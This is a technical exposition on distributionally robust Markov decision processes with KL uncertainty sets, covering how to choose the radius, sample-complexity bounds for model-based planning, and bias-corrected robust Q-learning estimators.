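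For small shifts, the error probability is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(Nδ/2). A target of 20% corresponds to Nδ ≈ 1.4, and a target of 10% to Nδ ≈ 3.3. Iyengar's rule with two outcomes sets nδ = 1.92, which gives an error of about 16%, so the two approaches agree closely. With 100 possible next states, the rule sets nδ at about 62 and the error is far below one in a million, so the data would almost certainly have ruled out the worst-case model in that ball.

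A planner with many states should apply the test to the whole worst-case model, because a distortion that is hard to see in one state can be obvious across a hundred. In the earlier example with 100 states and 50 visits to each, the total evidence against the worst-case model would average about 192 nats.

Anderson and colleagues compare two economies and find that, at the same penalty θ, nature's model is easier to detect when consumption growth is persistent. A planner who uses θ to express distrust of the model should therefore hold the detection error fixed and let θ vary from one problem to the next.

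Anderson and colleagues describe their test as deliberately too simple, since it compares only two equally likely models and forces a choice after a fixed sample. A more basic limitation is that past data contain no information about a change that happens tomorrow. One sensible response is to set N to the number of transitions between reviews of the model, so that the plan guards against changes that could go unnoticed until the next review. The choice between 10% and 20% still has no statistical basis. Easily detected changes can also be harmful, since a change that takes one observation to notice can still destroy the machine.

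### What caution costs and what it buys

Iyengar measured both sides on optimal stopping problems. At each step the planner either stops and collects a reward that depends on the state, or incurs a cost and continues to a random next state. He randomly generated the transition matrix and the payoffs, simulated one path of 100·|S|² steps, estimated the matrix from it, and built KL balls at confidence levels from 5% to 95%. The three runs had 100 or 200 states, horizons of 10 or 20 steps, and 40 or 80 possible successors per state.

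At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated matrix was exactly right. In the worst case over the balls, its value was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. Iyengar found that the two policies differed in only a few states, so a handful of changed decisions accounted for both effects. (The recursion he prints for the ordinary policy's worst case lets it choose its best action against nature, which would make the ratio exactly 1. This is presumably a misprint.)

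The gain is less impressive than it looks, because Iyengar judged both policies by the worst model in the balls used to design the robust one, so the robust policy can't do worse on that measure. The loss is more informative. With 100 states, each state had about 10,000 visits on average, so the radius was only about 0.006, yet the plan gave up 15%, evidently because small distortions at each of the ten steps add up.

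For a fairer comparison in the running example, suppose two planners each see 50 trials of the risky action. The ordinary planner takes the action if fewer than ten trials failed. The robust planner uses Iyengar's 95% ball and takes it if fewer than six failed. The table gives the average value each planner obtains.

| Chance of failure during the trials | Chance of failure afterwards | Ordinary planner | Robust planner | Difference |
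|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.98 | 8.62 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.92 | 8.00 | +0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.02 | 7.38 | +0.36 |

When conditions stay the same after the trials, caution loses more when the risky action is good than it gains when the action is poor, because the ordinary planner also uses the data on failures and usually avoids the action when it is poor. Caution helps more when conditions get worse after the data end. Even then, the robust planner takes the risky action 62% of the time, because the trial data contain no information about the coming change.

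This suggests testing candidate radii on perturbed models. The planner chooses perturbations that people who know the system find plausible, such as more frequent breakdowns or slower deliveries, and runs the ordinary policy and several robust policies on each. The perturbations should not come from the KL ball itself, or the test will have the same flaw as Iyengar's test. The planner should also hold some of them back until after choosing a radius, because the radius that scores best on a few perturbations will look better than it is, just as the action with the best estimated value does.

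The comparison should include current practice, which may be more cautious than any robust plan. Nilim and colleagues write that air-traffic management at the time treated every zone with a predicted storm as closed. A planner would behave the same way if its KL ball were so large that the worst outcome became certain. On one day in May 2001, aircraft avoided a large area that turned out to be clear. In their design, an aircraft can head towards a possible storm because updates arrive every 15 minutes and it can still turn away. Allowing for errors in the storm probabilities makes that plan more careful, but it can remain much less conservative than closing the zone.

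### Signs of a badly set radius

If the robust policy chooses the same action as the nominal policy in every state, the radius has only lowered the forecast. The radius may be too small, or there may be no plausible error that would change the decision. The planner can tell which by using the method of Ho and colleagues to compute the radius at which each choice would switch. If the smallest of these radii is 2, the nominal plan is already robust and the planner can stop worrying about δ.

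The best way to check whether the radius is too large is to read the worst-case probabilities. At δ = 0.5, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.495, compared with 0.1 in the nominal model. If the planner has seen five failures in 50 trials, the probability of seeing five or fewer under the worst-case model is about three in a billion. An engineer who knows the machine can often reject such a model without calculation. Inspection should start with the states where the robust and nominal policies disagree, because an absurd distortion elsewhere may not affect the plan.

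The planner can also use past performance to test the proposed set. If a firm has followed its existing policy for years, its average return is known fairly well, and the planner can compute that policy's worst-case value over the set. A worst-case value far below anything in the record indicates that the set is too cautious, unless the planner expects conditions to get worse.

The multiplier λ, which the search already produces, can be used to detect the same problem automatically. When λ is close to zero relative to the spread of next-state values, the radius is near or above log(1/p), the threshold at which the worst outcome becomes certain. If this happens at many states, the plan barely uses the estimated probabilities. The planner should exclude actions with a certain outcome from this count, since their multiplier is zero at any radius. It should also check each radius separately before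 shrinking them all, because a few rarely tried actions with very large radii can produce most of the near-zero multipliers.

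## How many simulator samples a robust plan needs

The centre of each KL ball is the simulator's distribution over next states. A simulator usually generates next states without giving their probabilities, so the planner estimates them from samples. The chosen radius δ stays fixed as samples accumulate because it covers errors in the simulator itself, which more samples don't reduce.

### The setting and the benchmark

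Most results assume a generative model, which is a simulator that the planner can start in any state with any action.

1. Draw N independent next states for every state-action pair.
2. Compute the frequency of each next state.
3. Run robust value iteration with a KL ball of radius δ around each set of frequencies.

The resulting policy is ε-optimal if, in every state, its worst-case value over balls around the simulator's true probabilities is within ε of the best possible. With S states, A actions and N draws for each state-action pair, the sample complexity is the total number of draws, N·S·A, needed to make the policy ε-optimal with a stated high probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

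Ordinary planning, without any ball, needs about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

draws. (This rate and the others below leave out constants and logarithms.) For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 draws per pair. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that no method can improve on this rate.

A crude argument gives the fourth power of 1/(1−γ) instead of the third. Values range up to 1/(1−γ), so an average of N sampled values has an error of about 1/((1−γ)√N). Over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the errors add up to 1/((1−γ)²√N), and setting this equal to ε gives N = 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). But the next value can't vary over its full range at every step, because the discounted variances along a path add up to the variance of the total reward. Accounting for this removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

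### Where the exponential factor came from

For each λ, the robust planner estimates log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] by taking the logarithm of a sample average. If the average is off by a small amount e, its logarithm is off by about e divided by E_P0[exp(−V/λ)], so the error is large when this expectation is small.

Since V can be as large as 1/(1−γ), the expectation of exp(−V/λ) can be as small as exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 this is exp(−10), and dividing by it multiplies the error by about 22,000. The error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of draws, so offsetting that increase takes about 485 million times as many draws.

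Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave the bound

S²A exp(1/(1−γ)) / (δ²(1−γ)⁴ε²).

Zhou and colleagues proved a similar bound earlier that year, but left the exponential inside an unspecified constant. The formula above simplifies Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem, in which the factor is exp((2λ+4)/(λ(1−γ))). Here λ is now a problem-dependent lower limit on the multiplier, so the factor is at least exp(2/(1−γ)).

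That part of the exponent is an artifact of the proof, which uses a grid of value functions and multipliers with a spacing of 1. Reducing the spacing to the smaller of 1−γ and λ would turn exp(2/(1−γ)) into a constant and add only a logarithmic term.

The rest of the exponent comes from combining two extremes that can't occur together. The proof takes exp(−V/λ) to be as large as 1 when bounding the sampling error, but as small as exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))) when dividing by the expectation. Subtracting the lowest value from V, as in the remedy for numerical underflow, avoids this mismatch. The worst outcome then contributes its full nominal probability p to the expectation, so the division increases the error by a factor of at most 1/p. In the running example at δ = 2, where λ = 1.94, the exponential bound on this factor is 173, the new bound is 10 and the actual factor is 9.5.

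### Bounds in p_min

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the exponential with 1/p_min², where p_min is the smallest non-zero nominal transition probability. If γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, exp(1/(1−γ)) is about 3 × 10⁴³, while 1/p_min² is 10,000. They thought some dependence on 1/p_min was unavoidable, because the planner has to estimate the logarithm of a mean that may be as small as p_min.

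Shi and Chi (2022) reduced S² to S and 1/p_min² to 1/p_min in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*. Their method is for fixed datasets, but the bound also covers a simulator that samples every state-action pair. They take p_min only over transitions that the optimal robust policy can encounter. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 preprint has the tightest bounds so far, credit Li, Wang and Si (2025) with removing the radius from the bound.

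The table applies these bounds to a problem with γ = 0.9, 100 states, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.1.

| Bound | Factor multiplying the ordinary cost | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S exp(1/(1−γ)) / (δ²(1−γ)) | 2 billion |
| Yang and colleagues | S / (δ² p_min² (1−γ)) | 1 billion |
| Shi and Chi | 1 / (δ² p_min (1−γ)) | 100,000 |
| Li, Wang and Si | 1 / (p_min (1−γ)) | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | see below | 67 |

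The first two rows have an extra factor S because the value function is computed from the same draws as the frequencies, so the early proofs required the frequencies to be accurate for every possible value function at once. Wang and colleagues avoid this by altering the model at one state at a time. They make state s absorbing and give it a fixed value θ, so the value function doesn't depend on the draws from s. If θ equals the value that s had before the change, the value function is the same as the original. They then only need to check a fine grid of θ values.

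The factor 1/δ² has a different cause. The early proofs multiplied the largest possible λ, which is 1/(δ(1−γ)), by the largest error in the average of exp(−V/λ). But when λ is large, exp(−V/λ) is almost constant and its average has very little error. For large N, the standard error of the plug-in estimate of the worst-case value is

λ · sd(h) / √N,

where h(i) is the factor by which nature multiplies the nominal probability of outcome i, and sd(h) is its standard deviation under P0. As δ shrinks, λ grows and sd(h) shrinks, and their product approaches the standard deviation of V. In the running example it is 3.18 at δ = 0.001, against 3 for an ordinary planner.

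Yang and colleagues noticed that their bound goes to infinity as δ goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary planning. They suggested treating the uncertainty set as a small perturbation of the nominal model and using the bound for ordinary planning. With their constants, at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this works only if δ is below about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

### Small and intermediate radii

Wang and colleagues bound λ · sd(h) through the variance of V under nature's worst-case transitions, so the saving of one factor of 1/(1−γ) carries over from ordinary planning. For δ up to 1, their upper bound is the ordinary cost multiplied by

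min{ exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √δ/(1−γ).

For δ between 1 and log(1/p_min), the multiplier is 1/p_min + exp(δ)/(1−γ).

They also prove lower bounds, which show that some problems of the given size defeat every method that uses fewer draws. For δ between 1−γ and log(1/p_min), the lower bound is the ordinary cost multiplied by

max{ 1, δ exp(δ)/(1−γ), δ²(1−γ)/p_min }.

For smaller δ, Shi and Chi showed that the robust problem needs at least as many samples as the ordinary one.

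The next table gives both multipliers for γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.01. Only the orders of magnitude matter, because the theorems omit constant factors. At δ = 3, the table also omits the lower bound's factor of δ, which is at most logarithmic in 1/p_min.

| Radius δ | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 127 | 27 |
| 3 | 301 | 201 |

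When δ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min, the robust plan needs no more samples than an ordinary one, up to constant and logarithmic factors. An uncertainty set this small can still matter, because at δ = (1−γ)² it lowers each expected next value by about 1.4(1−γ) standard deviations, which adds up to about 1.4 standard deviations over 1/(1−γ) steps.

However, a lemma in the theorem's proof requires at least (192/p_min) × log(36S²AN/(ηp_min)) draws per pair, where η is the allowed probability of failure. The theorem doesn't state this condition. With 100 states, ten actions, p_min = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the minimum is about 700,000 draws per pair, even if δ is tiny and ε is large. The claim that robust planning needs the same number of draws as ordinary planning is therefore proved only when ε is small enough that ordinary planning already needs about 1/p_min draws per pair.

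The number of samples needed is least certain at intermediate radii. At δ = 0.1, the bounds in the table differ by a factor of about 60. They are close again at δ = 3, so robust planning at that radius does need hundreds of times as many samples as ordinary planning. However, the new lower bounds apply only to very accurate plans. At γ = 0.9, where values can be as large as 10, ε must be below about 0.003 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.002 for δ = 3.

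The work is still a preprint, and some of its summaries disagree with its theorems.

- The introduction says that the gap between the bounds is never more than max{1/(1−γ), (1−γ)/p_min}, which is 10 for the values above. The preprint's own table of regimes gives √δ/p_min just below δ = 0.1, which is about 32.
- When p_min is below (1−γ)², the table of regimes uses the ordinary lower bound for radii up to √(1−γ), although the new theorems give a stronger one from 1−γ onwards. With γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.3, the theorems' bound is nine times as high.
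- A comparison table in the appendix leaves out the factor δ² from one of the new lower bounds, which overstates it a hundredfold at δ = 0.1.
- The preprint lists Shi and Chi's upper bound with 1/δ, but their paper has 1/δ².

None of these slips affects the theorems, and the second makes the results look weaker than they are.

### Why rare successors are expensive

Consider a gamble that pays 10 but fails with nominal probability 0.001, in which case it pays nothing. The failure hardly matters for ordinary planning, because ignoring it changes the gamble's estimated value by only 0.01. Ten draws are enough to estimate that value with a standard error of 0.1.

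The worst distribution in a KL ball of radius 1 raises the failure probability to 0.221, which gives the gamble a worst-case value of 7.79. If none of the draws fails, every distribution in the ball around the observed frequencies gives failure zero probability, so the plug-in estimate is 10. This happens 37% of the time with 1,000 draws and 5% of the time with 3,000.

Even after some failures have appeared in the sample, the worst-case calculation magnifies the remaining error in their estimated frequency. If the observed frequency is 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the robust plug-in estimate is 7.62 instead of 7.79, while the ordinary estimate changes by only 0.005.

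The next table gives the number of draws needed for a standard error of 0.1 as the failure becomes rarer. The numbers come from the large-sample formula, which is unreliable when the draws include few failures.

| Failure probability | Ordinary planner | Chi-square ball, radius 1 | KL ball, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 4,900 | 4,300 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,800 | 15,200 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2,600 | 42,700 |

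As failures become rarer, an ordinary planner needs fewer samples because the payoff varies less, but the KL planner needs more because the worst-case distribution can still give a very rare failure a substantial probability. The number of samples the chi-square planner needs levels off, since a chi-square ball of radius 1 allows a small probability p to rise only to about √p.

### When the problem becomes worst-path planning

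Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), nature can make every worst successor certain, and worst-path planning needs only about

SA/p_min

draws, whatever ε is. Wang and colleagues take this rate from Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), who also proved that no method can do better.

Planning can take fewer samples when δ is above a threshold, because the planner then only has to find out which successors are possible. In the gamble with a failure probability of 0.001, the threshold is δ = 6.91. Above it, the gamble is worth 0, and one observed failure establishes this exactly. A planner has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 3,000 draws. At δ = 6.46, just below the threshold, it needs about 90,500 draws to estimate the gamble's value with a standard error of 0.1, and about 9 million for 0.01.

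For a whole decision process, let η again be the allowed probability of failure. If a successor has probability at least p_min, the chance that N draws all miss it is at most exp(−N·p_min). There are at most S²A possible transitions, so log(S²A/η)/p_min draws per state-action pair are enough to sample all of them with probability at least 1−η. With 100 states, ten actions, p_min = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this is about 1,450 draws per pair, but the lower bound at δ = 3 and ε = 0.001 is about 200 billion, ignoring constants.

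The planner should take the minimum over the observed successors directly, instead of solving the KL problem around the observed frequencies. If the worst successor's frequency came out slightly below p_min, a ball with a radius just above the threshold would exclude the distribution that makes that successor certain. Panaganti and Kalathil quote a lemma from Zhou and colleagues on the same difficulty. If the worst outcome's probability p is above exp(−δ), the plug-in estimate is exactly right with high probability once N is large enough. The required N doesn't depend on ε, but it grows as 1/(p − exp(−δ))², so the guarantee requires many samples when p is close to exp(−δ).

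Worst-path planning doesn't always need fewer samples than ordinary planning. When the failure probability is 0.001, the ordinary planner reaches its standard error of 0.1 after ten draws, while the worst-path planner must keep drawing until a failure occurs.

### Total variation and chi-square sets

For other uncertainty sets, Shi and colleagues (2023) found rates that don't involve p_min. As Wang and colleagues report them, total-variation balls require the ordinary number of samples multiplied by min{1, (1−γ)/δ}, and the upper and lower bounds agree. For chi-square balls, the multiplier is at most 1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1−γ) and at least 1 + δ/(1−γ).

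Robust planning with a total-variation ball therefore never needs more samples than ordinary planning, and at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 it needs a fifth as many. One reason is that the ball narrows the range of values. Nature can always send probability δ (or all the remaining probability, if less) to the worst state, so the gap R between the values of the best and worst states satisfies R ≤ 1 + γ(1−δ)R. This gives R ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)), which is about 1.8 here, compared with 10 for ordinary planning. A KL ball can't guarantee the same reduction, because it doesn't let nature send the process to a state that the nominal model rules out.

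*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) was one of several steps toward the result for total variation. It studied balls in L_p norms, which include total variation, and matched the ordinary rate when both the ball and ε are small. The proof depends on a simple dual formula for the worst case, so, as the paper notes, it does not cover KL or chi-square sets.

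All these bounds cover the hardest problem of a given size, so a particular problem may need far fewer draws. Panaganti and Kalathil tested total-variation and chi-square sets on a gambling problem with 99 states, and policies learned from at most 3,000 draws per pair came close to the optimal robust policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their total-variation theorem requires more than 5 billion draws per pair, even before its logarithmic factor. They didn't test KL sets, and Wang and colleagues say their own results still need to be checked in simulations.

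### Risk measures, shared errors and constraints

Deng, Khan and Zou studied a planner who trusts the nominal model but applies the entropic value-at-risk at every step. This risk measure is the worst expected value over a KL ball, so their problem is equivalent to the robust one. When the risk level is p_min or less, the problem becomes worst-path planning.

In an s-rectangular uncertainty set, the actions in a state share an error budget, and the best policy may randomise. Yang and colleagues therefore had to cover infinitely many policies in their proof, and their bound for KL sets grew by a factor of A, the number of actions. Li, Wang and Si's bound for s-rectangular sets does not have this extra factor.

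A planner may also have to keep a second quantity, such as time spent in safe states, above a threshold in the worst case. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that such a planner may need to choose actions based on the past as well as the current state, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

In a version of their example, the first step leads to one of two states, each with nominal probability 0.5. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a safety score of 1. Both then lead to a last state, where the planner can collect one more unit of either reward or safety. The expected total safety score must be at least 1. A planner who remembers the first step takes whichever is missing, and so gets a total reward of 1 and a total safety score of 1 on every path.

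Suppose the planner sees only the last state, and a KL ball of radius 0.0201 lets the first probability lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for safety gives a safety score of 0.4 at the first step, so the planner has to choose safety with probability at least 0.6 at the end. The worst case for reward gives a reward of 0.4 at the first step, and the planner can add at most 0.4, for a total of at most 0.8. These worst cases come from different models, and a planner without memory has to allow for both.

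Ganguly and Ghosh therefore extend the state to include the safety score still required. For episodes of H steps, they claim that SAH⁵/ε² draws from a generative model are enough for total-variation, chi-square and KL sets, with the constraint violated by at most ε. This rate can't be complete for KL sets, because their error bound for those sets contains a factor exp(H/λ) that the rate omits. Shi and Chi's lower bound for finite horizons also grows as 1/p_min at large radii, and it applies here because a constraint that is always satisfied reduces the problem to the one they studied.

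### Average reward and learning without resets

The discounted rates grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they don't directly cover the problem of maximizing long-run average reward per step. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues studied the robust version of that problem in 2023. Ordinary theory often assumes that the process keeps returning to every state, but nature may be able to prevent this. Suppose a broken machine has a nominal 0.2 chance of repair at each step. If δ is at least log(1/0.8), or about 0.223, nature can reduce that chance to zero, and the machine stays broken. Proving a sample bound that relies on such returns therefore requires either assuming them for every model in the set or limiting the radius.

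A planner who learns by acting in the nominal environment can't choose where each sample starts. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with nominal probability 0.001. With a KL ball of radius 1, the worst-case model can raise this to 0.221 if the state is bad enough, so the robust value depends heavily on what the planner does there. Without a simulator that can start in that state, the planner has to take the action about 1,000 times for each visit.

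According to Shi and Chi, Wang and Zou showed in 2021 that an online method, which needs no simulator, can learn about as fast as its non-robust counterpart when nature has a fixed probability of replacing the nominal transition with an arbitrary one. In that model, nature adds the same total probability of a bad outcome everywhere and doesn't multiply the small probabilities that the learner has to estimate. Ganguly and Ghosh's 2025 statement that sample-complexity guarantees without a simulator were still an open question, even for problems without constraints, is therefore too broad for robust planning in general.

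## Learning without a model: Q-learning and the bias of log-expectations

A planner with a simulator can estimate the whole table of transition probabilities and then solve the robust problem. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that table can have ten million entries. For the same problem, Q-learning stores only 10,000 numbers, one for each state and action, and updates them as transitions arrive.

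Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After seeing a reward r and a next state s′, an ordinary Q-learner makes the update

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ],

where the step size α shrinks over time. The expression in square brackets is called the target. For a given Q, the target's average over possible next states is exactly the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the errors of individual targets cancel over many updates. This works because the ordinary equation contains a plain average, and a single draw is an unbiased estimate of a plain average.

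The robust equation contains the maximum over λ of −λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ, where V(s′) is max_b Q(s′,b). A learner that samples next states from the nominal model can compute a plug-in estimate of this maximum, but the estimate is too high on average.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

If the learner draws a single successor, the KL ball around the observed frequencies contains only the distribution that makes this successor certain. The plug-in estimate is then V(s′), and the robust target equals the ordinary one. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) point this out for a related family of sets in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In the running example, the learner would settle on a value of 9 for the risky action whatever the radius.

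Larger batches reduce the bias but don't remove it. Let g(λ) be the true expression inside the maximum, and let ĝ(λ) be the same expression with the frequencies from n draws in place of P0. The function −log is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives E[ĝ(λ)] ≥ g(λ) for every λ. The learner then maximises ĝ, and its maximum is at least as large as its value at the correct multiplier λ*. Therefore

E[ max_λ ĝ(λ) ] ≥ E[ ĝ(λ*) ] ≥ g(λ*),

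and g(λ*) is the true worst-case value. The logarithm and the maximum both push the estimate upwards.

When δ = 0.1, the risky action's worst-case value is 7.43. Ten draws contain no bad outcome with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the estimate is then 10. The estimate averages 7.86 over all possible samples of ten. If the learner were given the correct λ of 8.81 and only had to estimate the expectation, the average would be 7.54. About three quarters of the bias therefore comes from using the same ten draws to choose λ.

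| Draws in the batch | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 8.28 |
| 8 | 7.96 |
| 16 | 7.68 |
| No limit | 7.43 |

Averaging over many updates removes the noise in these estimates but not their bias. If a learner uses a fresh batch of four draws for every update, its estimate for the risky action settles at 8.28, so it keeps choosing that action even though the safe one, worth 8, is better by the robust criterion. With batches of eight, the estimate settles just below 8 and the learner chooses the safe action. In a longer problem the bias builds up, since a bias of b in every estimate can raise the values by as much as γb/(1 − γ).

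The set that Wang and Zou used avoids the difficulty. In it, nature has a fixed probability R of replacing the nominal transition, and the worst-case value is (1 − R) E_P0[V] + R min V. This is linear in the transition probabilities, so one sampled successor gives an unbiased target, provided that the learner can find the lowest value in its own table.

### Removing the bias with random batch sizes

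Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates a limit from batches of finite but random size. In 2022, Liu and coauthors used it for the first Q-learning method with KL balls. The learner estimates the worst-case next value for one state and action as follows.

1. Draw a random level N, where level n = 0, 1, 2, … has probability p_n = g(1 − g)ⁿ for a chosen g between 0 and 1.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) successors and compute the plug-in estimate from all of them.
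3. Compute separate plug-in estimates from the odd-numbered and the even-numbered draws, and subtract their mean from the full-batch estimate. Call the difference Δ.
4. Return V(s′₁) + Δ/p_N, where s′₁ is the first successor drawn.

To see why the bias vanishes, let m_n be the average plug-in estimate from 2ⁿ draws. At level n, the full batch has 2^(n+1) draws and each half has 2ⁿ, so Δ averages m_{n+1} − m_n. The learner reaches this level with probability p_n and then divides by p_n, which cancels. The average output is therefore

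m_0 + (m_1 − m_0) + (m_2 − m_1) + (m_3 − m_2) + …

Every term except the limit of m_n cancels, and that limit is the true worst-case value. In the running example, the sum is 9 − 0.40 − 0.32 − 0.32 − 0.28 − …, which converges to 7.43.

A single output can be far from this average. With g = 5/8, level 3 has probability 0.033, so the learner multiplies Δ by about 30. Suppose exactly one of the 16 draws at this level is a failure, and it isn't the first. The full batch gives 8.04 and the two halves give 10 and 7.06, so Δ is −0.49. The output is then about −4.7, even though no outcome is worth less than 0. The learner relies on small step sizes to average out such values.

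The expected number of draws is finite only if g > 1/2. Each additional level doubles the batch, so the level probabilities must fall by more than half from one level to the next. At g = 1/2, level n has probability 1/2^(n+1) and needs 2^(n+1) draws, so each of the infinitely many levels adds one draw to the expected total. Liu and coauthors chose g below 1/2, so each of their updates has an infinite expected sample count. They proved convergence but gave no rate.

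Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, repaired this by choosing g between 1/2 and 3/4. The upper limit keeps the variance finite. The frequencies in the full batch are the average of the frequencies in its halves, so the linear part of the estimation error cancels in Δ and only the curvature remains. This makes Δ² shrink by a factor of about 4 per level. Level n contributes about E[Δ²]/p_n to the variance, and these contributions have a finite sum if 1 − g is above 1/4. With g = 5/8, the value they recommend, an estimate takes five draws on average. (If rewards are also random and nature can distort them, the learner needs another five for the reward.)

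They bound the expected total number of samples by

SA / ( (1−γ)⁵ ε² p_min⁶ δ⁴ ),

leaving out constants and logarithms, for a Q-function whose root-mean-square error is at most ε. Here p_min also covers the probabilities of random rewards. This was the first finite bound for a model-free method with KL balls. It requires 1 − exp(−δ) to be at most p_min/2, which keeps the worst-case value a smooth function of the transition probabilities. In the running example, that allows radii up to 0.051, just enough to include the radius of 0.0444 at which the planner switches to the safe action.

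The bound is probably far from tight. Like the early model-based bounds, it goes to infinity as δ shrinks, and Wang and colleagues expected a better analysis to remove this. They also measured how the error grew with the horizon on a four-state problem known to be hard for Q-learning. The results suggested a fourth power of 1/(1−γ), the same as for ordinary Q-learning, instead of the fifth.

In a stock-control problem with δ = 0.5, their version had a smaller error than Liu and coauthors' version for any given number of samples, and its results varied less between runs. Demand was uniform over eight values, so this radius was well outside the range of the theorem. The method can evidently work there, although this has not been proved.

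### Accepting the bias and controlling it

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) returned to the plain plug-in estimate in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*. Their basic method draws a new fixed-size batch for every state and action, makes one update and discards the batch. It does not need to store the transition table, and it avoids heavy-tailed batch sizes.

The number of draws needed depends on how quickly the bias falls as the batch size n grows. An estimate from n draws has a random error of order 1/√n, and averaging over k updates reduces this error to about 1/√(nk) but does not reduce the bias. If the bias also fell only as 1/√n, reaching an error of ε would take about 1/ε updates with about 1/ε² draws each, or about 1/ε³ draws in total. Wang and colleagues prove that the bias falls as 1/n for small radii, so about 1/ε updates with about 1/ε draws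 each are enough, and the total has the usual order of 1/ε².

Their variance-reduced version runs in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner uses one large batch per state-action pair to compute an accurate robust update of its current table Q̂. It then uses small batches only to estimate the difference between the robust updates of the latest Q and Q̂. It computes both updates from the same draws, so most of the sampling error cancels when Q is close to Q̂. Each epoch halves the error bound, and the next large batch is four times as large. With γ = 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, seven epochs are enough. The learner can also continue past the planned end without changing its settings.

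The table compares the upper bounds with the cost of ordinary planning, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), for γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.0004.

| Method | Factor multiplying the ordinary cost | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel (2023) | 1 / ((1−γ)² p_min⁶ δ⁴) | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Fixed batches (2024) | 1 / ((1−γ)² p_min³) | 10⁸ |
| Variance-reduced (2024) | 1 / ((1−γ) p_min³) | 10⁷ |

The 2024 bounds don't contain the radius δ, and Wang and colleagues present them as the first bounds for KL balls to stay finite as δ goes to zero. In a supporting experiment on a two-state problem, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy hardly changed once δ was below 0.01.

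However, the theorems severely restrict the radius, requiring δ to be below p_min/24 (about 0.0042 in the running example). At that radius the risky action's worst-case value is still 8.72, so the theorems here cover only radii at which the robust plan matches the ordinary one. In a longer problem small distortions can add up and change the plan, but the theorems give no guarantee to a planner who fears a substantial error.

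The paper also claimed the best known upper bound for KL balls, with or without a model. That claim is out of date, because a later model-based bound by Wang and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.3 for the same parameters when the required accuracy is strict enough.

These bounds are a poor guide to how the methods compare in practice. On the four-state problem, with γ = 0.6 and 0.7, the variance-reduced method had the smallest errors. But the multilevel method did slightly better on average than fixed batches, despite its vastly larger bound. Its error curve was much rougher, as expected from its occasional extreme outputs.

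### Capping the level

Another compromise keeps the multilevel estimator but sets a highest level, N_max. If the random level is higher, the learner uses N_max instead, and it divides Δ by the probability of the level it actually uses. The telescoping sum then stops at m_{N_max+1}. The estimate has the same bias as a plain batch of 2^(N_max+1) draws, but with g = 1/2 it takes only N_max + 2 draws on average.

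With N_max = 3, the estimate for the risky action uses five draws on average and has a mean of 7.68, the same as a plain batch of 16 draws. A plain batch of five has a mean of 8.18. With N_max = 10, the bias falls to about 0.001 and the estimate uses 12 draws on average. It is much noisier than a plain estimate from 2,048 draws, so the learner still needs many updates, but the number of samples per update has a known upper limit. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) uses this construction for discounted problems and bounds the bias and variance for KL sets.

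Capping has mattered most for problems that maximise the long-run average reward. Their robust Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − ḡ + min_P E_P[ max_b Q(s′,b) ],

where ḡ is the unknown best average reward. There is no discount factor to shrink old errors, so even a small bias can be a problem. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the uncapped estimator of Liu and coauthors, with its infinite expected cost.

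*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) caps the level and obtains the first finite-sample bound for evaluating a fixed policy, of order 1/ε². It shows that the update does shrink the difference between the largest and smallest error. Adding a constant to all the values changes neither this difference nor the choice of action. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) uses the same capped estimator to learn a policy.

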